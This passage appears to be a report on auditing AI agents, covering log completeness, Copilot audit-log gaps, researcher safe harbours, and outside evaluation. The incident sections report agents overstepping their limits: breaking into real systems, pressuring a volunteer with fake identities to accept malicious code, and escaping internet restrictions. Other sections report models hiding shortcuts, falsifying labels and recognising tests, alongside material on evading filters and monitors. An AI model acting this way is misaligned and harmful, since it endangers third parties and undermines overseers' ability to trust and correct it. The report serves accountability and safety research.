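Log integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, the log is hash-chained. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

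Policy checkability comes with a formal proposition. Suppose that a rule π needs a set of fields *F*, and that *S* contains every step of the agent's work that could help to decide it. If some field in *F* is missing from the log *L* for every step in *S*, then

π(*L*) = ⊥

where ⊥ means that the log can't show whether the agent complied with the rule or violated it. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it has a large practical consequence. A vendor that omits one field makes every rule that needs the field uncheckable, however many millions of events it logs. What a rule needs can depend on the case. If a rule requires approval only for emails with customer data, a log showing that an email had none settles the matter without an approval field.

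The paper offers an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence that such gaps are common. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. This evidence is indirect because the scan looked for security flaws and did not measure how much of an agent's activity each project could reconstruct. Nian and colleagues reason that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but they used their own scanner and examined no commercial products, so the count can't show how Cowork or Copilot compares.

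### One rule tested on several records

Suppose the bank forbids sending customer data outside the bank without approval. To check whether a message broke this rule, an auditor must know whether it went outside the bank, contained customer data, and had prior approval. For example, an employee might ask Cowork to reply to a mortgage broker, and the agent might email the broker a customer's name and address.

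| Record | What it shows | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative log | The employee signed in and uploaded a file | The email, its contents and any approval | Undecidable |
| Chat record | The employee asked for a reply, and Claude wrote one containing the address | Whether the reply was sent, and any approval | Undecidable |
| Session transcript | The agent called an email tool with this text and recipient, and the tool reported success | Any approval given by clicking a button | Undecidable |
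| Transcript plus an event showing that the employee approved the call | Everything the rule needs | Nothing | Complied |
| Transcript plus an event showing that the call went ahead automatically | Everything the rule needs | Nothing | Violated |

The administrative log's fields, listed in Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, include the time, person, event type and network address. The log identifies chats by number and omits their titles and contents. It can show who signed in from an unfamiliar place, but not whether the bank's rule was followed.

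The session transcript comes much closer to showing whether the employee approved the action. If the employee typed "yes, send it" after reading the draft, the transcript would show those words, and the bank could mark the case as complied. But if the employee approved by clicking a button, the transcript would not show it, because its format has no field for clicks.

According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the event stream does show whether the user approved or rejected each action or the action went ahead under existing permissions. By default, however, it leaves out the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs. On its own, it could show that someone approved an email without showing what the email contained, so the bank needs both records to check whether the rule was followed.

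The records share an identifier for the user's account, but to join them the bank may have to match each approval to an email by time and tool name. If the agent sent three emails within a minute and the employee approved only two, the bank might not be able to tell which one broke the rule. The bank also has to define approval. An older event reference from Anthropic distinguishes temporary from permanent permission, so the bank must decide whether an employee who permanently allowed the email tool in March thereby approved an email sent in June.

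Software that checks transcripts can also wrongly treat missing text as harmless. Anthropic cuts each tool input and text result after 10,000 bytes unless the customer requests a higher limit, up to about one mebibyte. A customer's account number on the fifth page of a long letter could be cut. PDFs and images appear only as placeholders. Anthropic marks the affected blocks as truncated, and a well-designed checker would return "undecidable" for them if it found no customer data in the readable part. The transcripts also omit the system prompt and the model's reasoning, so they can't show whether either one mentioned the rule that the agent broke.

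Finally, no field records whether a message contains customer data. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can check mechanically, and their example of a rule it doesn't cover is a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. The bank could search each message for names and addresses in its customer database. That would find "14 Elm Road" but may miss "the dentist on Elm Road who remortgaged in May".

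### The missing entries in Copilot's log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was generating entries in Microsoft's audit log to test a feature his company was developing when he found by accident that some were missing. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally recorded that Copilot had opened it for them. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the record did not appear, and this worked for any file.

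An employee about to join a competitor could have used it to read confidential documents unnoticed. heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry. If so, a customer could have searched the log for empty entries afterwards, but ordinary questions that involved no file might have left similar ones.

Korman reported the flaw on 4 July, the day he found it. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft later told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same date. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not assign it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. He published his account himself, then learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity,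 had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

Microsoft first said it was withholding a CVE number because the fix would reach customers automatically, so they did not need to do anything. That is reasonable for future log entries, but the fix does not restore entries that were already missing, which an organisation might be relying on in a lawsuit or an investigation into stolen data.

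Most of the detail comes from Korman, who was in a dispute with Microsoft over disclosure. Microsoft's fix and severity rating support his account of the flaw, and heise online also reports that the company did not inform those affected. The number of missing entries is unknown. Korman thinks the log of any organisation that used Copilot before the fix is probably wrong, but he infers this from how easily he triggered the flaw.

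### What an empty log proves

A bank that used Cowork in March could know that it had no audit trail. If asked whether an employee had used the agent to open a customer list, it would have to say that it couldn't tell and look for other evidence. A bank that used Copilot had a log, but if the record of the employee opening the list was missing, the bank could search the log, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the employee had not opened it.

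Suppose the bank initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a departing employee used Copilot to read the list. If the log catches every access, an empty log reduces that chance to zero. If the log misses 30% of accesses, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If the employee knew how to avoid the log and certainly would have, the chance is still 20%. The empty log is then no evidence either way, though the bank would treat it as proof of innocence.

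Customers can look for such faults by performing actions that should leave a record and checking whether it appears. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog tested Microsoft's tool for building agents this way. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of events that should be logged. Four types of event were missing, including changes to an agent's authentication and to its conversation logging. An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have removed the need to sign in, turned off conversation logging and extracted the agent's data anonymously, without the security team seeing the changes or the conversations.

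Microsoft fixed all four by October. When Datadog tested again in November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Knowles found that the events appeared only some of the time, so one successful test is weak evidence that the log is complete. If a log drops one event in ten at random, the bank needs 29 test actions for a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. It also has to vary the actions, because some flaws appear only with particular requests. Repeating ordinary summary requests would not have exposed Korman's flaw, which depended on asking Copilot to leave out the link.

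When records are missing, an auditor may still be able to tell from the text itself which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly shifts a model's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the key can then work out which of several agents wrote each passage, even if the text has lost its labels. With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all identifying information, its score for identifying agents was only 22% to 24%, against 0% to 4% for the comparison methods.

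This could help the bank find out which agent drafted a leaked letter, but not whether anyone approved sending it. Someone also has to add the signal before the accident, by controlling how the model picks tokens. Customers of the leading closed models have lost most of that control, so in practice the provider would have to add the signal.

### Privacy and zero data retention

A complete log of the bank's agents would contain a lot of customer data, and an attacker who got into it might learn more than the agents would ever have leaked. Anthropic returns transcripts without masking passwords or personal details, and it keeps transcripts from users' own computers for six years unless the customer sets a different period.

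Vendors therefore have a good reason to record less by default. Microsoft leaves the text of Copilot prompts and responses out of its main audit log for privacy and security reasons, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Investigators retrieve it with a separate tool. Cowork's event stream always included the text of prompts, according to Anthropic's older event reference, but current versions leave it out unless the customer changes a setting on its staff's computers. Sessions that start on the web or a phone never include it.

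Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither inputs nor outputs, so no one can steal them from the vendor or obtain them from it by court order, but an auditor can't get them from the vendor either. On OpenAI's agent tools, zero data retention also disables the tracing features, which record the steps of an agent's run. A bank that chose zero data retention to protect its customers would have to record those steps in its own software.

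Anthropic's Compliance API omits Claude sessions on users' computers from its list if they fall under zero data retention. If an auditor requests one by its identifier, the API returns the same error as for a session that never existed, has expired, or belongs to an organisation the auditor may not read. The bank should know which of its sessions fall under zero data retention, but an outside auditor who has only the API could mistake the list for a complete one.

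Less drastic settings also involve a trade-off. Anthropic lets a company choose how long to keep conversations, with a minimum of 30 days, but the choice applies to the whole organisation. If the bank's payments team needs a short period, the mortgage team's records will be deleted on the same schedule, and lengthening the period later does not restore them. The bank can copy the records it needs into its own archive first, and it may be legally required to keep some of them.

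Nian and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the conflict, including selective recording, redaction, encryption and storing a hash in place of the text. A log entry for the bank's rule could contain the time, the outside recipient, a label for customer data, the approver's name and a hash of the email. The bank could then check whether the email followed the rule without keeping a second copy of the customer's address. In a dispute, the bank could retrieve the email from its mail server and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

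This approach depends on accurate labels. If the labeling software misses one message in 20, the log will show some emails as compliant when they broke the rule, and nobody can find those errors without the text. The bank could keep the full text of a small random sample under tight access controls, which would let it estimate the error rate while storing far less personal data than if it kept every message.

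### Logs from the vendor and logs of the bank's own

The bank can get around some of these limits by collecting its own records, and it may have to do so for its customer-service agent. If that agent runs on Anthropic's developer platform, the Compliance API supplies administrative events but no prompts or responses. The bank controls much of the software around the model, so it can save the prompts and responses itself, along with every tool call and approval.

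Good logging doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the customer's rules, and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Aegis also keeps a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so an employee would not notice the delay.

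Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its developers selected, but that result is weak evidence of how it would perform against new attacks. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a bank whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 unnecessary interruptions daily. Its records identify the program that made a call but not the full chain of agents that led to it.

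The bank can add such a program to a finished product like Cowork only through the connections that Anthropic offers. These connections differ in who writes the record and who keeps it.

| | Transcripts from the Compliance API | Event stream to the bank's collector | The bank's mail server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | Anthropic | Anthropic's software | The bank |
| Who keeps it | Anthropic | The bank | The bank |
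| Text of an email | Yes, up to a size limit | Only if the bank turns it on, and then possibly shortened | Yes, if the email passes through the server |
| Approval in Cowork | Only if the user typed it | Yes | No |
| Main blind spot | Anything that never reached Anthropic's servers | Events that the software fails to send | Everything the agent did apart from email |

The event stream therefore still depends on Anthropic, which decides which events exist and what they contain, although the bank stores them. Events can also be lost without warning. In an early version, Cowork silently dropped them if the bank had restricted Cowork's network access and forgotten to add the bank's collector to the list of permitted addresses. Customers can lose vendor records through their own mistakes too. Anthropic warns that a program that retrieves only sessions updated since its last request can permanently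 miss one that was still being processed, and it recommends overlapping the periods by a few minutes.

When a company runs Claude's desktop app through Bedrock or another outside cloud, the app writes a file on the user's computer for each Cowork session. The file contains the full text of prompts, responses, tool inputs and tool results, along with the permission decisions. Anthropic does not receive it. Of Anthropic's records described here, this is the only one that could often be enough to show whether the bank's rule was followed.

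The file sits unencrypted on the computer of the person whose conduct may be in question, and deleting the session deletes the file. The app can link the entries with keyed hashes, but it stores the key in a file beside the log, so someone who can edit both could probably alter an entry and recalculate the hashes. The hashes also don't show whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log. To use this file as evidence, the bank would have to copy it somewhere safer soon after each session. Anthropic recommends the OpenTelemetry export for keeping an audit trail but cautions that it is not a complete record of a session.

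In November 2026, Anthropic added inference hooks to its Enterprise plan. They send each prompt and tool response to a server that the customer controls, which allows or blocks it. The check takes place before the material reaches Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, so it could stop an employee from giving Claude a customer list. But if Claude sends an email, the server would receive the email tool's response only after the email had gone. The bank would still need a filter on its mail server to enforce its rule.

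An administrator who wanted to hide a mistake might be able to edit the bank's own mail server logs, but could not change a transcript through the Compliance API, which gives customers read-only access. A regulator investigating the bank would therefore want Anthropic's copy. The bank still needs its own logs to catch a fault like Copilot's.

Comparing the mail server's records with the transcripts is the best check on both. Suppose the mail server recorded 412 emails sent by Cowork in a month, but the transcripts contain only 405 successful calls to the email tool. The difference might come from sessions under zero data retention, a script that sent several emails at once, or a fault in Anthropic's logging. The bank could start by checking who received the seven unmatched emails and asking the employees whose accounts sent them about those emails.

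## Safeguards, terms of service and permission to test

To find out whether its agent would give a customer's address to a stranger, the bank has to send the messages a con artist would send. Nothing in those messages shows the vendor that the customer is fictional or that the person typing works for the bank, so the vendor may treat the test as an attack.

### What stands in the tester's way

The model may refuse to help. If the bank asks Claude to write 500 messages in the voice of a con artist, Claude might decline, because a criminal could use the same messages.

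A filter may also stop a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. A safety tester could trigger them far more often, because a test of hacking ability consists almost entirely of requests that the classifiers are meant to detect, and thousands of systematic questions on any subject might resemble distillation.

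Rate limits cap how much an account can use a model in a given period. The bank needs 300,000 conversations to detect a one-in-100,000 leak, which would take three and a half days at 60 conversations a minute but about seven months at one a minute. Personal subscriptions leave less room for large tests. In October 2026, according to an earlier version of the guide to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Max plan subscribers could spend half of their weekly allowance on Mythos 5.1 and Fable combined before they had to buy credits or switch models.

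A vendor that suspects misuse can suspend the account. If the bank tests its agent from the account that serves its customers, a false alarm could shut down its customer service. An academic might lose access to a model that several unrelated studies depend on.

The contract gives the vendor the right to do this. Terms of service usually require customers to follow a usage policy that bans certain kinds of output, so testers who try to produce such output break the contract, whatever their reason. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory negotiate their own contracts, which may also cover what they can publish.

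### The product and the model inside it

A test of the product measures what a user can get from it while its safeguards are working. Measuring what the underlying model could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights requires testing the model itself, because a score that is right for the product can be badly wrong for the model.

Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted, and Anthropic described its cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model. The score of zero was therefore accurate for the product, at least against users who didn't try to evade the filters, but it would have been a false negative as a measure of the underlying model's abilities.

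The false negative is harder to notice when another model answers, because the score can look ordinary, whereas most testers would question a zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most applications Opus 4.8 takes over when the filters flag a hacking request, and Opus 5 when they flag a biology request. Suppose a tester gives Fable 5.2 a set of 100 hacking tasks, of which the underlying model could solve 76. The filters divert 90 tasks to Opus 4.8, which solves 27, and Fable 5.2 solves eight of the other ten. The tester records a score of 35%, which is wrong for both models.

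Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would tell users whenever the older model took over, so a tester could exclude the diverted tasks. But only ten tasks would remain, and they would be the ones least likely to trigger the filters.

Mythos's scores can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a cybersecurity benchmark score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 but no comparable score for Fable 5.2. A customer who expected Fable 5.2 to do as well on the same tasks would be disappointed. On a scientific research benchmark, where the safeguards rarely matter, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

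An evaluator also has to find out how easily an attacker could get past the filters. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, including some that used 30 publicly known tricks for evading safeguards, and the model complied with none. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal trick in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal trick in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks completely, so the underlying model's abilities still matter even if the filters are good.

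Turning off the filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the weights. To avoid those, the evaluator needs a helpful-only model. Mythos 5.2 isn't one, since even approved users may encounter refusals, so an evaluator who gets a low score from it still has to check whether the score reflects the model's ability or its refusal training. A helpful-only model is riskier to lend, because it has no trained resistance to malicious users. It is also a poor guide to how the released model behaves, since the extra training may have changed more than its refusals.

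### Seven companies' policies in 2024

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated independent testers. They checked eight things for one major AI system from each company, including whether the company had a programme for researchers, promised not to sue them, explained its enforcement decisions and let users appeal. They also collected their own and their colleagues' experiences of testing AI systems.

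Most of these companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models, such as finding ways around safeguards. Existing protections for research mainly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

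Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, because Midjourney gives no refunds and blocks previously used credit cards and email addresses.

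Fear of suspension also led some researchers to choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or to share their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely release. Applicants to researcher programmes had the impression that knowing someone at the company helped.

The findings about company policies are the stronger evidence because anyone could check the documents. The accounts of researchers' experiences come from people who chose to do this work, as the paper acknowledges, and leave out those who were too worried to start, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for a remedy, and they note that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. The known suspensions don't show how likely a suspension was, because there is no count of how many researchers ran such tests.

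### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

The paper proposes two protections. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Those rules might require researchers to avoid other people's data and keep a flaw confidential for 90 days. The company would waive any conflicting terms of service and treat the research as authorised under US computer-crime law. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. But a company can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, which could be a problem for someone testing whether an image generator produces illegal pictures.

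The legal risk had some basis in fact. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But the newspaper was already in court against the company, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an ordinary safety researcher.

A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access that the company could trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

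One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protections depend on conduct, which can be judged afterwards, so anyone who caused harm or broke the disclosure rules would lose them. This works well for lawsuits but less well for filters and suspensions, because the vendor has to act before it knows what the user will do and can't take back a dangerous output. Approval in advance deals with that problem better than appeals do, provided universities are willing to accept the liability.

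### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protections, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which shares six authors with the paper, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the 2024 review, so it is not independent confirmation.

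In January 2026, HackerOne, which had introduced a widely used safe harbour for security research, launched an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any company could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith testing from conflicting terms of service and promises not to take legal action, even against researchers who bypass technical protections. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions, so it resembles the first of the two proposed protections without the second. It also binds only the company that adopts it, so if the bank adopted it for its own agent, an outside tester would still need permission from the model's provider.

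Companies have also opened more ways to report problems. In March 2026, OpenAI began a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has excluded jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) from its security bounty but accepted reports of them by email. In one version of that bounty's policy, Anthropic presumes that researchers who follow its rules are acting in good faith, but keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether they are. Longpre and colleagues objected to the same condition in 2024.

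Of the seven companies, OpenAI has adopted part of the legal protection, and Anthropic has a weaker version aimed at security research. It is unclear whether the other five have gone beyond their 2024 policies. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still called for both protections and pointed out that developers could grant them by contract without waiting for a law.

### Who can get fewer safeguards

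By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put more effort into vetting users than into general protections for researchers. The table shows their cybersecurity tiers, based on Anthropic's current guide to its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general release | No application needed | Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards |
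| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 for authorised attacks on computer systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users; the US government helps review them | Mythos 5.2 for testing critical systems, such as power grids |
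| OpenAI, standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Anthropic has a separate programme for life scientists. AISI has had still more help from OpenAI, which gave it in-depth access and custom technical support to test the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

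These programmes are a clear improvement on 2024 for independent security researchers. Someone with a paid Claude plan, a government ID and a description of their work can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. But individuals can't apply for the tiers that permit work on attacks, and they can't ordinarily get reduced refusals on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

University laboratories can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but its instructions for Red Team Access describe only companies' internal attack teams, security-testing firms of two sizes and government teams. A laboratory that wants to measure how well Claude can hack, without securing any particular system, fits none of these categories. An applicant's location can also matter. The earlier version of Anthropic's guide listed among the possible reasons for refusal the applicant's legal environment and the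 risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access.

The programmes also do little for people who study harms outside cybersecurity and biology, such as the bank testing for leaked addresses or a psychologist testing how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis. Those testers still depend on the general terms of service.

An outside auditor that uses Mythos 5.2 to attack the bank's systems needs separate approval to work for clients. If it gets approval as a managed service, it can give the bank a finished report but not the model's raw output, so the report would be harder for the bank to check. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data, so it could see an auditor's test questions. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5, it promised not to train new models on the data but allowed itself to use it for safety purposes, which could include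 adjusting the filters the auditor was testing.

### A test that reached real people

Providers have a strong reason to be careful about lifting safeguards. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, using seven models, of a task in which AI agents had to break into simulated computer networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had turned off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents open internet access.

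In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

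Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, so this is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it seems. One agent publicly posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public.

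AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. An error in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route, although agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's staff were not monitoring the runs live, and they had not told the agents what they must not do online because AISI had not thought this necessary. The filters were off, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

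The incident shows that a test without filters can endanger people who never agreed to take part. It is a weaker argument for excluding independent researchers, since AISI, a government institute that both companies trusted, would have passed almost any vetting. Better limits on what the agents could reach would have done more to prevent the problem than further checks on the testers. A researcher who asks a chatbot for forbidden text, without giving it tools or internet access, can't cause this kind of accident, though the text might be dangerous.

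### Changes to outside testing

AISI said it would restrict internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI had two incidents to respond to. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told it that an environment meant to be offline had been connected to the internet by mistake. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

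AISI notified OpenAI of its own incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. The next day, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also cover isolation, password handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. OpenAI also planned to bring evaluators, government institutes and other laboratories together to discuss shared practices. The announcement set no new rules for testers.

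Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter isolation and monitoring for the company's own research. Automated monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI did not extend these requirements to outside testers. If it did, a national institute could probably meet them, but a university laboratory with three researchers would struggle to have someone on call all night.

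## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A small laboratory could meet strict security rules more easily if its researchers worked on the developer's own systems, where isolation and monitoring are already in place. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents that no customer sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one at a leading AI developer to March 2026, and OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in November. Embedded evaluators have found things that no API test could have shown them, but the companies still control much of what the evaluators can examine and publish.

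### What a test of the finished model leaves out

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. During internal testing, OpenAI models bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually see a model.

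A final checkpoint also reveals little about how the model was trained. If a model cheated early in training and then learned to hide it, its answers through an API could look the same as those of a model that never cheated. Google's researchers compared a model's reasoning at the start and end of a training run and found that it had stopped mentioning its shortcuts. An outsider would need the same checkpoints or records to make that comparison.

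The developer's own monitoring is even harder for outsiders to test. AI companies use agents for their own research and operations, and run monitors that flag suspicious behaviour for staff to review. If a company's monitors cover 80% of its agents' activity and flag 95% of the harmful actions they cover, and staff follow up half of the flags, the company catches 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 38% of harmful actions. A tester with a copy of the monitor could confirm the 95% figure but not the other two, which depend on how the company set up its systems and how its staff spend their time.

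Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's results page, covers three days of tests on a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its output mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Embedded evaluators can read records of a model's real work for the company, which is less easily mistaken for a test.

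METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied on a halfway arrangement in which each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning text, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. This let METR assess the companies as well as their models. But a company's description of its monitoring mostly shows what the company believes about it, and the best way to test that belief is to attack the monitors.

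### METR's three engagements

METR has worked inside Anthropic twice and inside OpenAI once. The details in the table come from Charnock and colleagues and from two summaries of the latest engagement, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
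|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | How much AI is speeding up AI research |
| Staff | One person | A small team from METR and Redwood Research | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Access | Some of the monitoring systems, to attack | Records of the incident, but no queries to the model and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews, but no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |
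| Result | Several previously unknown vulnerabilities | A public report that quotes the agents' reasoning | An estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before |

The March pilot is the clearest success of the three. One person found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed, which gave it a chance to fix them before a misbehaving agent could exploit them. The number of flaws found doesn't show how many remain, but a second tester working independently would help estimate that. If one tester found six flaws and another found five, with three in common, a rough estimate of the total would be 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The testers would have found eight between them, so about two would still be undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both testers tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

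At OpenAI, METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, under much tighter limits. The investigators could not query the model involved. If a transcript showed an agent deciding to break into a server, they could read its stated reason, but they could not change one fact, such as whether the server was part of the exercise, and see whether the agent still did it. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether a model misunderstood its task or knew it was doing wrong. The investigators also lacked direct access to the infrastructure data, so they were less likely to find actions missing from the agents' own records.

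The incident was so large that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain something serious. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 1,089 flags, of which 999 are false alarms. At five minutes each, one person would need about 91 hours to check all the flags, more than a six-day visit allows. The investigators could share the work or check a sample, but a sample might miss the few transcripts that explain what happened.

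Even this short visit let the public learn more about the incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's report did quote it. Readers of METR's report could therefore judge some of the agents' motives for themselves, though only from the passages the investigators had found and chosen.

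### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The third engagement took about 28 person-weeks, roughly nine times as many as the March pilot. The evaluators investigated how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. If AI speeds up its own development enough, safety work may not keep pace, and outsiders would have little warning.

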